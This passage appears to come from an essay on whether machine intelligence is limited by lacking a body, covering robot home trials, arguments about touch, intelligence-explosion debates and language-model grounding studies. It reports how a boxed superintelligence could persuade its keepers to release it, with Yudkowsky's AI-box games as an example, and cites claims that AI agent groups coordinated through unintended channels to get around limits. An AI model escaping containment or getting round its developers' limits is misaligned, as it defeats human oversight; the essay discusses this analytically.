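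Robots learn movements partly from *demonstrations*. A person steers a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar camera images. This works for handling towels, which can crumple in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for each. Companies also train robots on video of people doing chores. Tesla's workers, for instance, have worn helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding T-shirts.

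In September 2026 the Californian company Figure AI tested how well such training carries over to new places. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives the results. The tasks included folding towels, making beds and picking things up, and the evaluation was blind. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Robots with the same hardware and the same task practice, but without the earlier broad training, succeeded in 9%. No task in the test made up more than 1.9% of the broad training data, and success rose predictably as Figure added more of that data.

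Bernard (2026) wrote in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* that the cleaning went almost without problems, but the robots failed 183 times. If a household job consists of five such tasks, each with an independent 56% chance of success and only one try allowed, a robot will finish about 6% of jobs without help. If each job has ten tasks, the robot would have to succeed at about 99% of the tasks to finish nine out of ten jobs. Still, Shakey's builders had to paint its boxes, while these robots successfully handled beds and towels that were new to them more than half the time.

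Robots do better in familiar places. The company Figure reported in 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, nearly all of them doing repetitive work in spaces people had arranged for them.

Household robots are much rarer. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a first batch of 100 SeeLight S1 robots had gone into household testing by June. One of them fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, though in a model flat. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) described a San Francisco company offering home cleaning by humanoid robot.

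### The argument about touch

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies were training these machines on the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes a video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long, though she can still see as well as before and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A camera pointed at her hands would record the movements but not the sensations that guide them.

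Brooks also disputes the idea that enough data will solve any problem. Learning systems for speech, pictures and text all succeeded after engineers had prepared the data in ways that suited it. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. People have recorded sound, pictures and words for a long time, but they have hardly begun to record touch or play it back, so nobody knows what the equivalent preparation for touch would be. Brooks expected the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a stake in this, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

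Readers of his essay raised two good objections. The first was that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, has a job and lives independently. Brooks answered that she handles things very differently from other people, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the right one. The second objection was that sceptics had made the same argument about language. They thought a machine could not master words without experiencing what they stood for, and language models then mastered them from text alone. But those models had the whole internet to learn from, and no comparable record exists of what hands do.

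The evidence since then supports parts of both positions. Figure's test shows that training on broad data carries over to unfamiliar homes better than Brooks's essay would suggest. But towels are an easy case. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had explained that a robot can fold them by pinching and pulling, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch. Holson also proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had learned several of Holson's tasks, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. Touch may therefore be less essential than Brooks thinks, at least for a slow robot working where it can see. Yet the robot Figure introduced in October 2025, a few weeks after Brooks's essay, has touch sensors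 in its fingertips.

### A limit or a lag

The record supports the view that machines' physical skills are lagging rather than permanently limited. Human hands and the brains that control them are physical, so physics does not forbid an equally skilful machine, and machines have kept acquiring physical skills that once seemed out of reach. In 2014 three robots at Carnegie Mellon University completed 1,000 kilometres of autonomous travel through its buildings, at least a thousand times as far as Shakey ever went. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) points out that humanoids can now perform athletic feats, but that laundry is the harder test.

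The lag could still last a long time for some skills, and more intelligence would shorten some parts of it more than others. More intelligence already helps with the planning that Kirsh thought insect-like robots could not do. Huh and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general AI model, to a humanoid with a spatial memory and a library of ready-made movements. In a kitchen that was new to it, the robot used stored images to work out where some out-of-sight medicine was, then fetched it. The robot needed no extra training for that kitchen, so a better general model can make the same robot more capable almost at once.

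A better model cannot give a robot a sense of touch if its hand has no sensors, though it might help engineers design some. Robot fingers also wear out, and Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Data on touch is slow to collect because someone has to handle real objects. Testing is slow too, because engineers must run a robot through thousands of attempts to confirm that it fails only once in thousands.

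Larger robots are also more dangerous. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, so its motors must put in at least eight times as much energy to keep it upright. If it falls, that energy can go into anyone nearby, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. He expects future "humanoids" to have wheels, as the SeeLight S1 already does, and simple grippers.

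These difficulties matter most where a machine has to fit into a place that people have built for themselves. If the owners can change the place, a clumsy machine may be good enough. Brooks notes that soft packaging for home deliveries and robots with suction cups developed together, because suction cups pick up soft packages faster than any other kind of robot hand. A combine harvester is clumsy too, but farmers have laid out whole landscapes so that it can drive through them.

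## The brain in a vat: can a mind grow powerful without a world to act on?

Philosophers have long imagined a mind that cannot act on the world, a brain kept alive in a vat while a computer feeds it false sensations. A program sealed inside a computer would be in a similar position. The limit claim is most plausible for such a mind. But most AI systems are connected to the outside world, so it matters which arguments about the limits of a sealed mind also apply to a connected one.

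### A world inside a computer

The philosopher David Chalmers, who co-wrote the paper about Otto's notebook, later examined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level machines would lead to machines more intelligent than any person, which would lead to machines as far above people as people are above mice. The last step depends on what he calls a *proportionality thesis*, that any gain in intelligence brings at least the same percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers.

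Chalmers worried about what such machines might do, so he suggested developing them inside a simulated world, with no robot body and no contact with people. Their makers could watch them before deciding whether to let them out. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" but explained that nobody could achieve it, because a simulation is useless if nobody looks at it, and looking at it lets information out. A superintelligent program that knew about people could work out what to say to make them release it. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played such a program in typed conversations with two volunteers who had been sure they would not let it out. Both released it. To prevent such persuasion, the makers would also have to stop information getting in, including any hint that someone had designed the program's world. Chalmers thought this might contain early systems for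 a while, but not a superintelligence.

Sealing the program in would also limit how much it could improve. Nothing in the simulation can think faster than the computer running it allows. If the makers simulate a whole physical world, including the matter that forms the program's brain, most of the computing power goes into simulating matter. They could instead give the program a simple world and run its mind separately, as video games do with their characters. But a program that looked inside its own simulated head would find no brain, and Chalmers expects it would conclude, like Descartes, that mind and body are separate. It could not redesign its mind unless the makers gave it special access to its own code. Chalmers accepts that an intelligence explosion in a virtual world might be limited for these reasons, but thinks this could be an advantage because people would have more time to study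 the early systems.

### Heylighen's reply

Francis Heylighen replied in 2012 with *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, which argues that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment, and that it grows out of a rich, continuous exchange of sensation and action. People learn by doing things and seeing what happens, and take in a great deal of information along the way. A sealed program gets nothing from outside, so on this view it has nothing to adapt to. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to appear instead in a network of people, computers and other technology that he calls the Global Brain.

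In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can supply them. They could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings as well as its brain, which would take more computing power.

Simulation is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine could never have what a human mind gets from its surroundings, but a simulation contains only what its makers put into it and whatever follows from that. A program inside could work out consequences that the makers had missed, perhaps a great many. But if the makers don't know that a certain mould kills bacteria, and nothing else they have included implies it, the program could not discover penicillin, however intelligent it was. To let it learn such things, they would have to connect it to the real world.

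Heylighen's emphasis on the amount of information exchanged is also open to question. *From AGI to ASI* describes Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people form deep models of the world partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know into a few words and guess what others mean. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data might never need to do this. Lawrence is writing about communication, and Heylighen mainly about the senses and movement, but the suggestion makes it less obvious that more bandwidth always leads to more intelligence.

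### What repeated square roots show

Heylighen also doubted that self-improvement would become a runaway process. Repeating an operation on its own result often makes the results settle toward a fixed value. Taking square roots repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, then about 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and 1.15. The results approach 1, as they do from any positive starting number. A program that kept improving itself might likewise change less each time.

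The example shows that a self-feeding process can level off, but not where it does so. Suppose that x is a designer's intelligence, with people at 1, and that each designer produces a successor by the rule

successor's intelligence = c × x^p

Repeated square roots are the case in which c is 1 and p is ½. Other values give very different results:

| c | p | First four successors, starting from people | In the long run |
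|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10, 32, 56, 75 | Approaches 100 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10, 79, 513, 2,748 | Approaches 10 billion |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46 | Grows without limit |

The first three rows all level off, but only the first would reassure someone worried about superintelligence. Nobody knows which values, if any, describe AI systems designing other AI systems. To show that such systems will level off near human intelligence, Heylighen would need evidence about those values as well as the arithmetic.

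Chalmers considered a similar possibility, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He thought such diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that Chalmers's argument failed because a series of shrinking gains can have a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection, but the conclusion then depends on whether such a series of machines will exist. Chalmers agreed that this was the real issue and said he had no conclusive argument for it.

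He added that greater speed might be enough, even without better ways of thinking. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Another difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers noted that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. The percentages therefore mean little until someone connects them to particular things a machine can do.

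Another reason Heylighen gave to expect levelling off was that a sealed program would lack values to guide its improvement. According to Chalmers, Heylighen's only support for this was that values need a rich environment. If they do, a machine with a rich environment wouldn't have the problem.

### Chollet and the "no free lunch" theorem

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made a broader case in his November 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that an intelligence explosion could not happen even to a machine with a body and a place in the world. All intelligence is specialised, he wrote, and there is no such thing as general intelligence. The essay's opening paragraphs, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, cite a 2015 survey of AI researchers in which 29% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion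 likely or highly likely and another 21% considered it a serious possibility. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, replied to the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet based his claim partly on the *no free lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in the 1990s, after Wolpert had proved similar results for learning. Roughly, all methods perform equally well, including random guessing, when averaged over all possible problems, counted equally.

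To see why, suppose a coin is flipped three times and all eight possible sequences of heads and tails are equally likely. After two heads, the full sequence must be either heads-heads-heads or heads-heads-tails. These are equally likely, so no method can predict the third flip better than guessing. By the same reasoning, even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails.

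The theorem thus assumes a world in which the past is no guide to the future. To show how little it implies about other worlds, Yudkowsky uses an eighteenth-century rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

The table compares it with a specialist that always puts the chance of heads at 73% and with a predictor that assigns every sequence the same probability.

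| Flips seen so far | Specialist | Laplace's rule | All sequences equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 heads, 0 tails | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 73% | 67% | 50% |
| 70 heads, 930 tails | 73% | 7% | 50% |
| 500 heads, 500 tails | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 heads, 0 tails | 73% | 99.9% | 50% |

If the coin really does land heads 73% of the time, the specialist is right from the start, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred flips. With other biased coins, Laplace's rule soon does much better. With a fair coin it ends up close to 50%, so it predicts almost as well as if it had assumed the coin was fair. A person is more general still. If the flips go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, a person will soon spot the repetition, whereas Laplace's rule will settle on a one-third chance of heads every time.

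In a world with regularities, then, some methods are more general than others. The theorem is true, but if it ruled out machines far more intelligent than people, it would also rule out people being better at solving problems than octopuses. Chollet may still be right that intelligence has no single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence is not one linear quantity, and that very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. It adds that such failures don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as a high IQ test score doesn't show that a system has broad abilities.

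### The octopus, the Moon and children without company

Chollet also asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use its eight arms or survive more than a few days, because human brains have built-in expectations of hands, a mouth that suckles and eyes in a moving head.

Nobody can run this experiment, and Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the brain that controls movement may be too specialised to cope. But he also suggests that a brain could be born with strong expectations and still unlearn them if it lived long enough. For example, a version of Laplace's rule that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted gives heads a 73% chance, just as the specialist does. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, that estimate falls to 13% after a thousand flips.

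People can also overcome the limits of their reflexes by learning deliberately. They drive cars and fly aircraft, though their distant ancestors did neither. Yudkowsky expects that people at a control panel could learn to operate an octopus-like robot, or could write a program that learned to. He also points out that people have walked on the Moon. They could work there because the laws of physics are the same there as on Earth, so what they had learned still applied. But they also needed a rocket that hundreds of thousands of people had helped to build. The Moon landings are therefore good evidence against Chollet's claim that human intelligence is narrow, but they also support his claim that individuals depend on civilisation.

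Chollet's next example was children who grow up without human company. He wrote that they become "effectively animals" and can't learn language later. The evidence is poor, since there are few well-documented cases and many of the children had also suffered severe neglect. But children clearly need other people to develop normally. Yudkowsky compares this with eyesight, which doesn't develop properly in a child who sees nothing. Our ancestors grew up with light and other people, so they never needed brains that could develop without them. It doesn't follow that engineers couldn't build one, or that they would have to give a machine twenty years of human company.

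This exposes a gap in much of Chollet's essay. He shows that a mind needs some experience, but to rule out a sudden intelligence explosion he has to show that it needs a lot of experience or can gain it only slowly. Yudkowsky asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body.

### A sealed program that outgrew its makers

Chollet thought that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had nothing to read and few problems to practise on. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his observation that billions of people have lived and none has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI over a long period, but he expected each such AI, like any single person, to be unable to design something greater than itself.

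The board game Go was a good test of this, because people had been building up knowledge of it for more than two thousand years. In 2017, shortly before Chollet's essay, the company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules instead of studying records of human games as the earlier AlphaGo had. It learned by playing itself and adjusting its neural network after each batch of games. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. No human working alone could have rediscovered so much about Go, even in a lifetime. Yudkowsky saw no good reason why a more general program couldn't similarly overtake human knowledge of how to reason or do science.

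AlphaGo Zero may have been able to grow strong while sealed off from the outside world because it had a perfect copy of everything that matters in Go. The rules fit on a page, a computer can apply them exactly, and the end of each game shows who won, so the games it played against itself were real games of Go. Mathematics is similar in some ways, because a computer can check a formal proof without any outside information. But nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or an economy. A program that practised on an inaccurate simulation of either would get better at dealing with the simulation, including its mistakes.

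A sealed mind can become far more capable than its makers if they can put the whole of the relevant world in with it. This refutes the general claim that intelligence can't grow without outside contact, but it doesn't show that a sealed program could become good at medicine.

### Testing the arguments on other cases

Earlier in 2017, a group including Ben Garfinkel and Miles Brundage had parodied impossibility arguments about machine intelligence in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The paper gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One argues that size has no clear meaning, since a thing can be taller than a person but lighter. Another argues that a person and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. Cranes and cargo ships are larger than people, so the arguments must be faulty. Yet people make both arguments about intelligence,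 as in the dispute over whether an AI can ever be more intelligent than a team that includes it.

The parody is a way of finding arguments that prove too much. It doesn't show that intelligence is like size, or that superintelligent machines are possible. Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees for the same purpose. Chollet had written that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would be solving the great unsolved problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replies that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets either, but we can't infer from their failure what humans can do. All human brains are about the same size and work in about the same way, so we may learn little from their differences about a mind with a very different design. Chollet's point that no individual has ever designed a greater intelligence has the same weakness, since nobody had put a satellite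 into orbit until the 1950s either, despite billions of human lives.

Some arguments for a limit pass this kind of test. A crane can't be ten kilometres tall because its weight increases faster than the strength of its supports. This argument doesn't prove too much, because it gives a mechanism that engineers can use to estimate the greatest possible height. An argument that intelligence will level off needs a mechanism and some numbers too.

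### Bottlenecks

The best candidates for what limits a mind's growth are *bottlenecks*, slow steps like those that weaken Bostrom's argument about brain power. Chollet compares a brain to a factory's conveyor belt, which isn't worth speeding up if the workers beside it can't keep up. He thinks every self-improving system would run into such steps. He also claims that science has advanced only at a steady rate, even though it keeps gaining better tools and more people.

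Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, which it could have done only if people kept finding ways around bottlenecks. But he broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent progress of science, and blamed bureaucracy. He also accepted that bottlenecks would reduce the benefit of faster thinking. He suggested that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but still had to wait for ordinary computers to run their programs, progress might be only 50 times as fast.

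If a fraction s of the time a process takes now goes on steps that faster thinking can't shorten, even infinitely fast thinking can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/s. Yudkowsky's figure of 50 implies that such steps take up about 2% of the time. If they took up 20%, the greatest possible speed-up would be a factor of five. The two men's disagreement is largely about the size of this fraction, which neither of them measured.

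In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence of this kind to question the idea that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster for long enough to leave people far behind in a short time. One of his reasons is that progress gets harder as a field matures, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. For example, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but economists quoted in *From AGI to ASI* estimate that keeping this up now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady improvements, for instance in how well programs play chess. He doesn't conclude that machines can never be more intelligent than people.

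*From AGI to ASI* shares his doubt that such growth could be sustained, and says that growth in finite natural systems normally slows and levels off. But it gives a reason why AI research might be an exception for a while. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades. If an AI system could do the same work, a company might start 20 times as many copies within hours by moving computers from other tasks, or within weeks by installing new ones. That would help with thinking, but not with experiments that take a fixed time.

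A fixed delay in making hardware would prevent a literal explosion, but it may still permit growth far faster than any human institution has had to deal with. In a 1996 essay that he later disowned, Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed after every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers says. If making each new generation of chips also takes three months, and no amount of thinking can shorten this, each doubling takes more than three months and the speed never becomes infinite. But it could still double nearly four times a year, an almost sixteenfold increase.

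### When the mind is connected

Developers have mostly not followed Chalmers's advice to keep advanced AI in a virtual world. Today's systems learn from human writing, search the web and operate other software. Even where developers set limits, an AI system may get around them. According to *From AGI to ASI*, groups of AI agents that couldn't reach a goal by ordinary means have repeatedly begun to coordinate on other methods, sometimes through channels nobody meant to give them.

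Connected systems could also have a much broader exchange with the world than any person. Engineers can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can pool what they learn afterwards. A million copies working for an hour would gather about 114 years of experience between them. Some could control robots while others watched telescopes or talked to customers. If intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the environment, as Heylighen argued, such a system might have more of what intelligence needs than a person does.

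The copies would not be a million times as useful as one. *From AGI to ASI* warns that watching others isn't always enough to learn how to act, and that nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical systems gains by working together. Human groups often combine their thinking badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of human speech and expects machines to do better. His explanation and prediction are plausible, but a single chess game is weak evidence for either.

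More copies wouldn't make events in the world happen faster, either. If a drug has side effects that appear after five years, a million copies will have to wait five years to see them, unless they find another way to predict them. *From AGI to ASI* connects this with a deeper worry, that systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form truly new ones. According to the paper, a language model trained only on science from before Newton probably couldn't have worked out general relativity, even with as much text as today's models have. The model would probably have needed to develop new concepts from observations and then test them, and the testing would have taken time.

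Connecting a mind to the world therefore removes some of these obstacles and leaves others. Heylighen's objection that a sealed program lacks experience and values no longer applies, and the mind is no longer limited by the knowledge its makers put into the simulation. The examples of the octopus and the children without company show only that a mind needs suitable experience, which a connected machine can get. Chollet's claim about civilisation even begins to weaken his case, because a connected machine can draw on the knowledge that civilisation has stored.

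Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and the limits of physics apply to both sealed and connected minds, though the physical limits may be very far off. A connected machine might be able to widen some bottlenecks, for example by building more chip factories, which a sealed one could not do. The connected machine would still have to wait for the factories to be built and for slow experiments to finish, and how long would depend on what it was trying to do.

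## Language models: what systems without bodies have done

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It may be connected to the world in many ways, but it has no body. If thinking partly consists of the workings of a body, as the constitution claim holds, such a program ought to have limitations that more text can't fix. Language models are the best available test of this claim, but an imperfect one, because people with bodies wrote almost everything the models first learned from.

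### Grounding

Someone who knew no Chinese and tried to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find every word defined by other Chinese words, and would never learn what any of them referred to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) to ask how symbols could mean something to the system that handles them, and not only to the people who read its output. *Grounding* is the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Harnad thought a system would have to get it through the senses, by linking some of its symbols directly to what it perceives.

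As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticizing the older kind of AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, as Shakey's planner did. A language model instead turns each word into a long list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers as it learns how people use the word. These lists reflect a good deal about the world. "Snow" often appears near "cold" and "white" because snow is cold and white, so the pattern has a cause outside the text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that word patterns with the right kind of cause may be all the grounding a model needs, though it only sketches the argument. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad still maintains that language models have no grounding in the senses or in movement, and suggests that constraints built into human language may explain some of their success without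 such grounding.

Researchers can measure how similarly models and people handle concepts, although no experiment can settle whether a model means anything by a word like "snow".

### Rating a flower without smelling one

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 features. Seven features were fairly abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five were about moving parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The researchers gave the models the same instructions as the people, with one change. They asked how much human beings experience things through their senses, because a model asked about its own sensory experience would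 answer that it had no body.

Two people never agree perfectly on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with a person less than another person would. The table gives the number of features on which they found no reliable sign that the model agreed less.

| Model | Abstract features (out of 7) | Senses (out of 6) | Movement (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
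| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. The more closely people tied a feature to vision in their ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between features, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how visual a word is rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Ratings for touch also improved, though neither model had learned from touch. Other changes between the models, which the companies have not fully disclosed, may also have contributed to the improvements.

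Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. Only the second would support the constitution claim, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The models in the table date from 2023 or soon after, and later results differ somewhat. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave a small OpenAI model extra training on people's ratings and then tested it on a separate set of words. They measured how closely the model agreed with people about which words have similar links to the senses and movement, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. It also made the model's treatment of movement more like people's, even though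 the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. But extra training in a question-and-answer format did little to improve the model's ratings, so the model may have learned how people fill in a rating scale more than what smelling or kicking is like. Still, it closed much of the gap with people without a camera or limbs, using only the reports of people who have senses and bodies.

The gap was much larger on a less guided task. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract words and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind, a task psychologists had earlier given to people. The models produced more word associations than people did and fewer feelings. When the researchers compared the kinds of answer each word drew, no model's pattern correlated with the human one by more than 0.38, whereas two groups of people would agree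 at above 0.9. On a rating task, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing. The models could report which experiences matter to a concept when asked about them, but did not bring them up in the way people do.

Not every such difference is a defect. A model that associates "justice" with "law" more readily than with anger may still draft a good contract. Some evidence also suggests that acting and reading can produce similar internal representations. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compared language models with a simulated agent that had learned to carry out actions. The agent's representations resembled those of some language models almost as closely as language models' representations resemble one another. But the agent had learned to follow instructions in ordinary language,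 so some of the resemblance may have come from the words.

### Ma and Narayanan's definitions

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan define an intelligent agent as one that has motivation, predicts what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience. They chose these four abilities to fit five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. They then ask what each ability requires.

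Ma and Narayanan argue that an intelligent agent needs grounding, meaning a connection to something outside its symbols, but not a body. Prediction doesn't need grounding, they argue, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone, but the other three abilities they consider do. An agent can't prefer one state of affairs to another unless something outside its symbols makes one better, and it can't learn what causes what unless it can act and observe the results. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all this, as it does for a chess program that tries moves and finds out whether it wins.

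Much depends on their definition of embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world", which seems to make every running program embodied, because it runs on a computer that takes up space. They answer that the same computation could run on a different computer, so the hardware is not part of the agent. But a computation does nothing until some hardware runs it, which is close to Bennett's complaint about computational dualism. Leaving out the hardware is reasonable for studying what kinds of thinking are possible, but it is a poor starting point for working out what a data centre can do to its surroundings, or what could stop it.

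Their idea of grounding is also much broader than Harnad's. It includes ties to anything outside the symbols, such as the rules of a game or a person's approval of an answer. If winning at chess is enough for grounding, then intelligence probably does require grounding, but the requirement is easy to meet.

Finally, they describe intelligence as mastery over one's environment, and infer that an agent in a digital environment needs no feel for physical things. They accept that sensory experience in a body may be the only practical way to get that feel, though they think a machine could in principle learn it from recordings. Because the limit claim is about the physical environment, this concession matters more to it than their conclusion does. They make a good case that an intelligence could lack a body of its own, but they leave open how much power it would have over matter.

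### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a lack of hands has not held these systems back much. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which no smaller whole number except 1 divides exactly. Primes thin out among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis was true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

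error in the estimate < (√x × ln x) ÷ 8π

where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. Up to a million, for instance, there are 78,498 primes. The formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many, and Schoenfeld's bound guarantees an error below 550. People could always check a case like this by counting. The proof establishes the bound for every larger number too, including those far too large for anyone to count up to.

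The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

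Language models have solved other problems with less human guidance. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). It was one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. The agents proved that the equations for flowing fluids can lead to infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

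In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying two large grids of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. The school method takes about n³ steps. The proof established that the best possible method takes about n^2.25. For n = 10,000, that is roughly a thousandth as many steps, ignoring constant factors. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion in its training text would have answered 2 as well.

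Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this race. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but wrote that solved problems are only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Their objection is serious, but it concerns the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to think that a body would have helped with the proofs.

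### Borrowed bodies

A defender of embodied cognition can reply that language models depend on bodies indirectly. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues that the models' success does not discredit a graded role for the body in language, because they learned from texts written by people with bodies. The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued in 2000 that even mathematics grew out of bodily experiences, such as collecting objects and moving along a path. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains. They point out that if it contains a lot, the boundary between knowledge from words and knowledge from the body becomes blurred.

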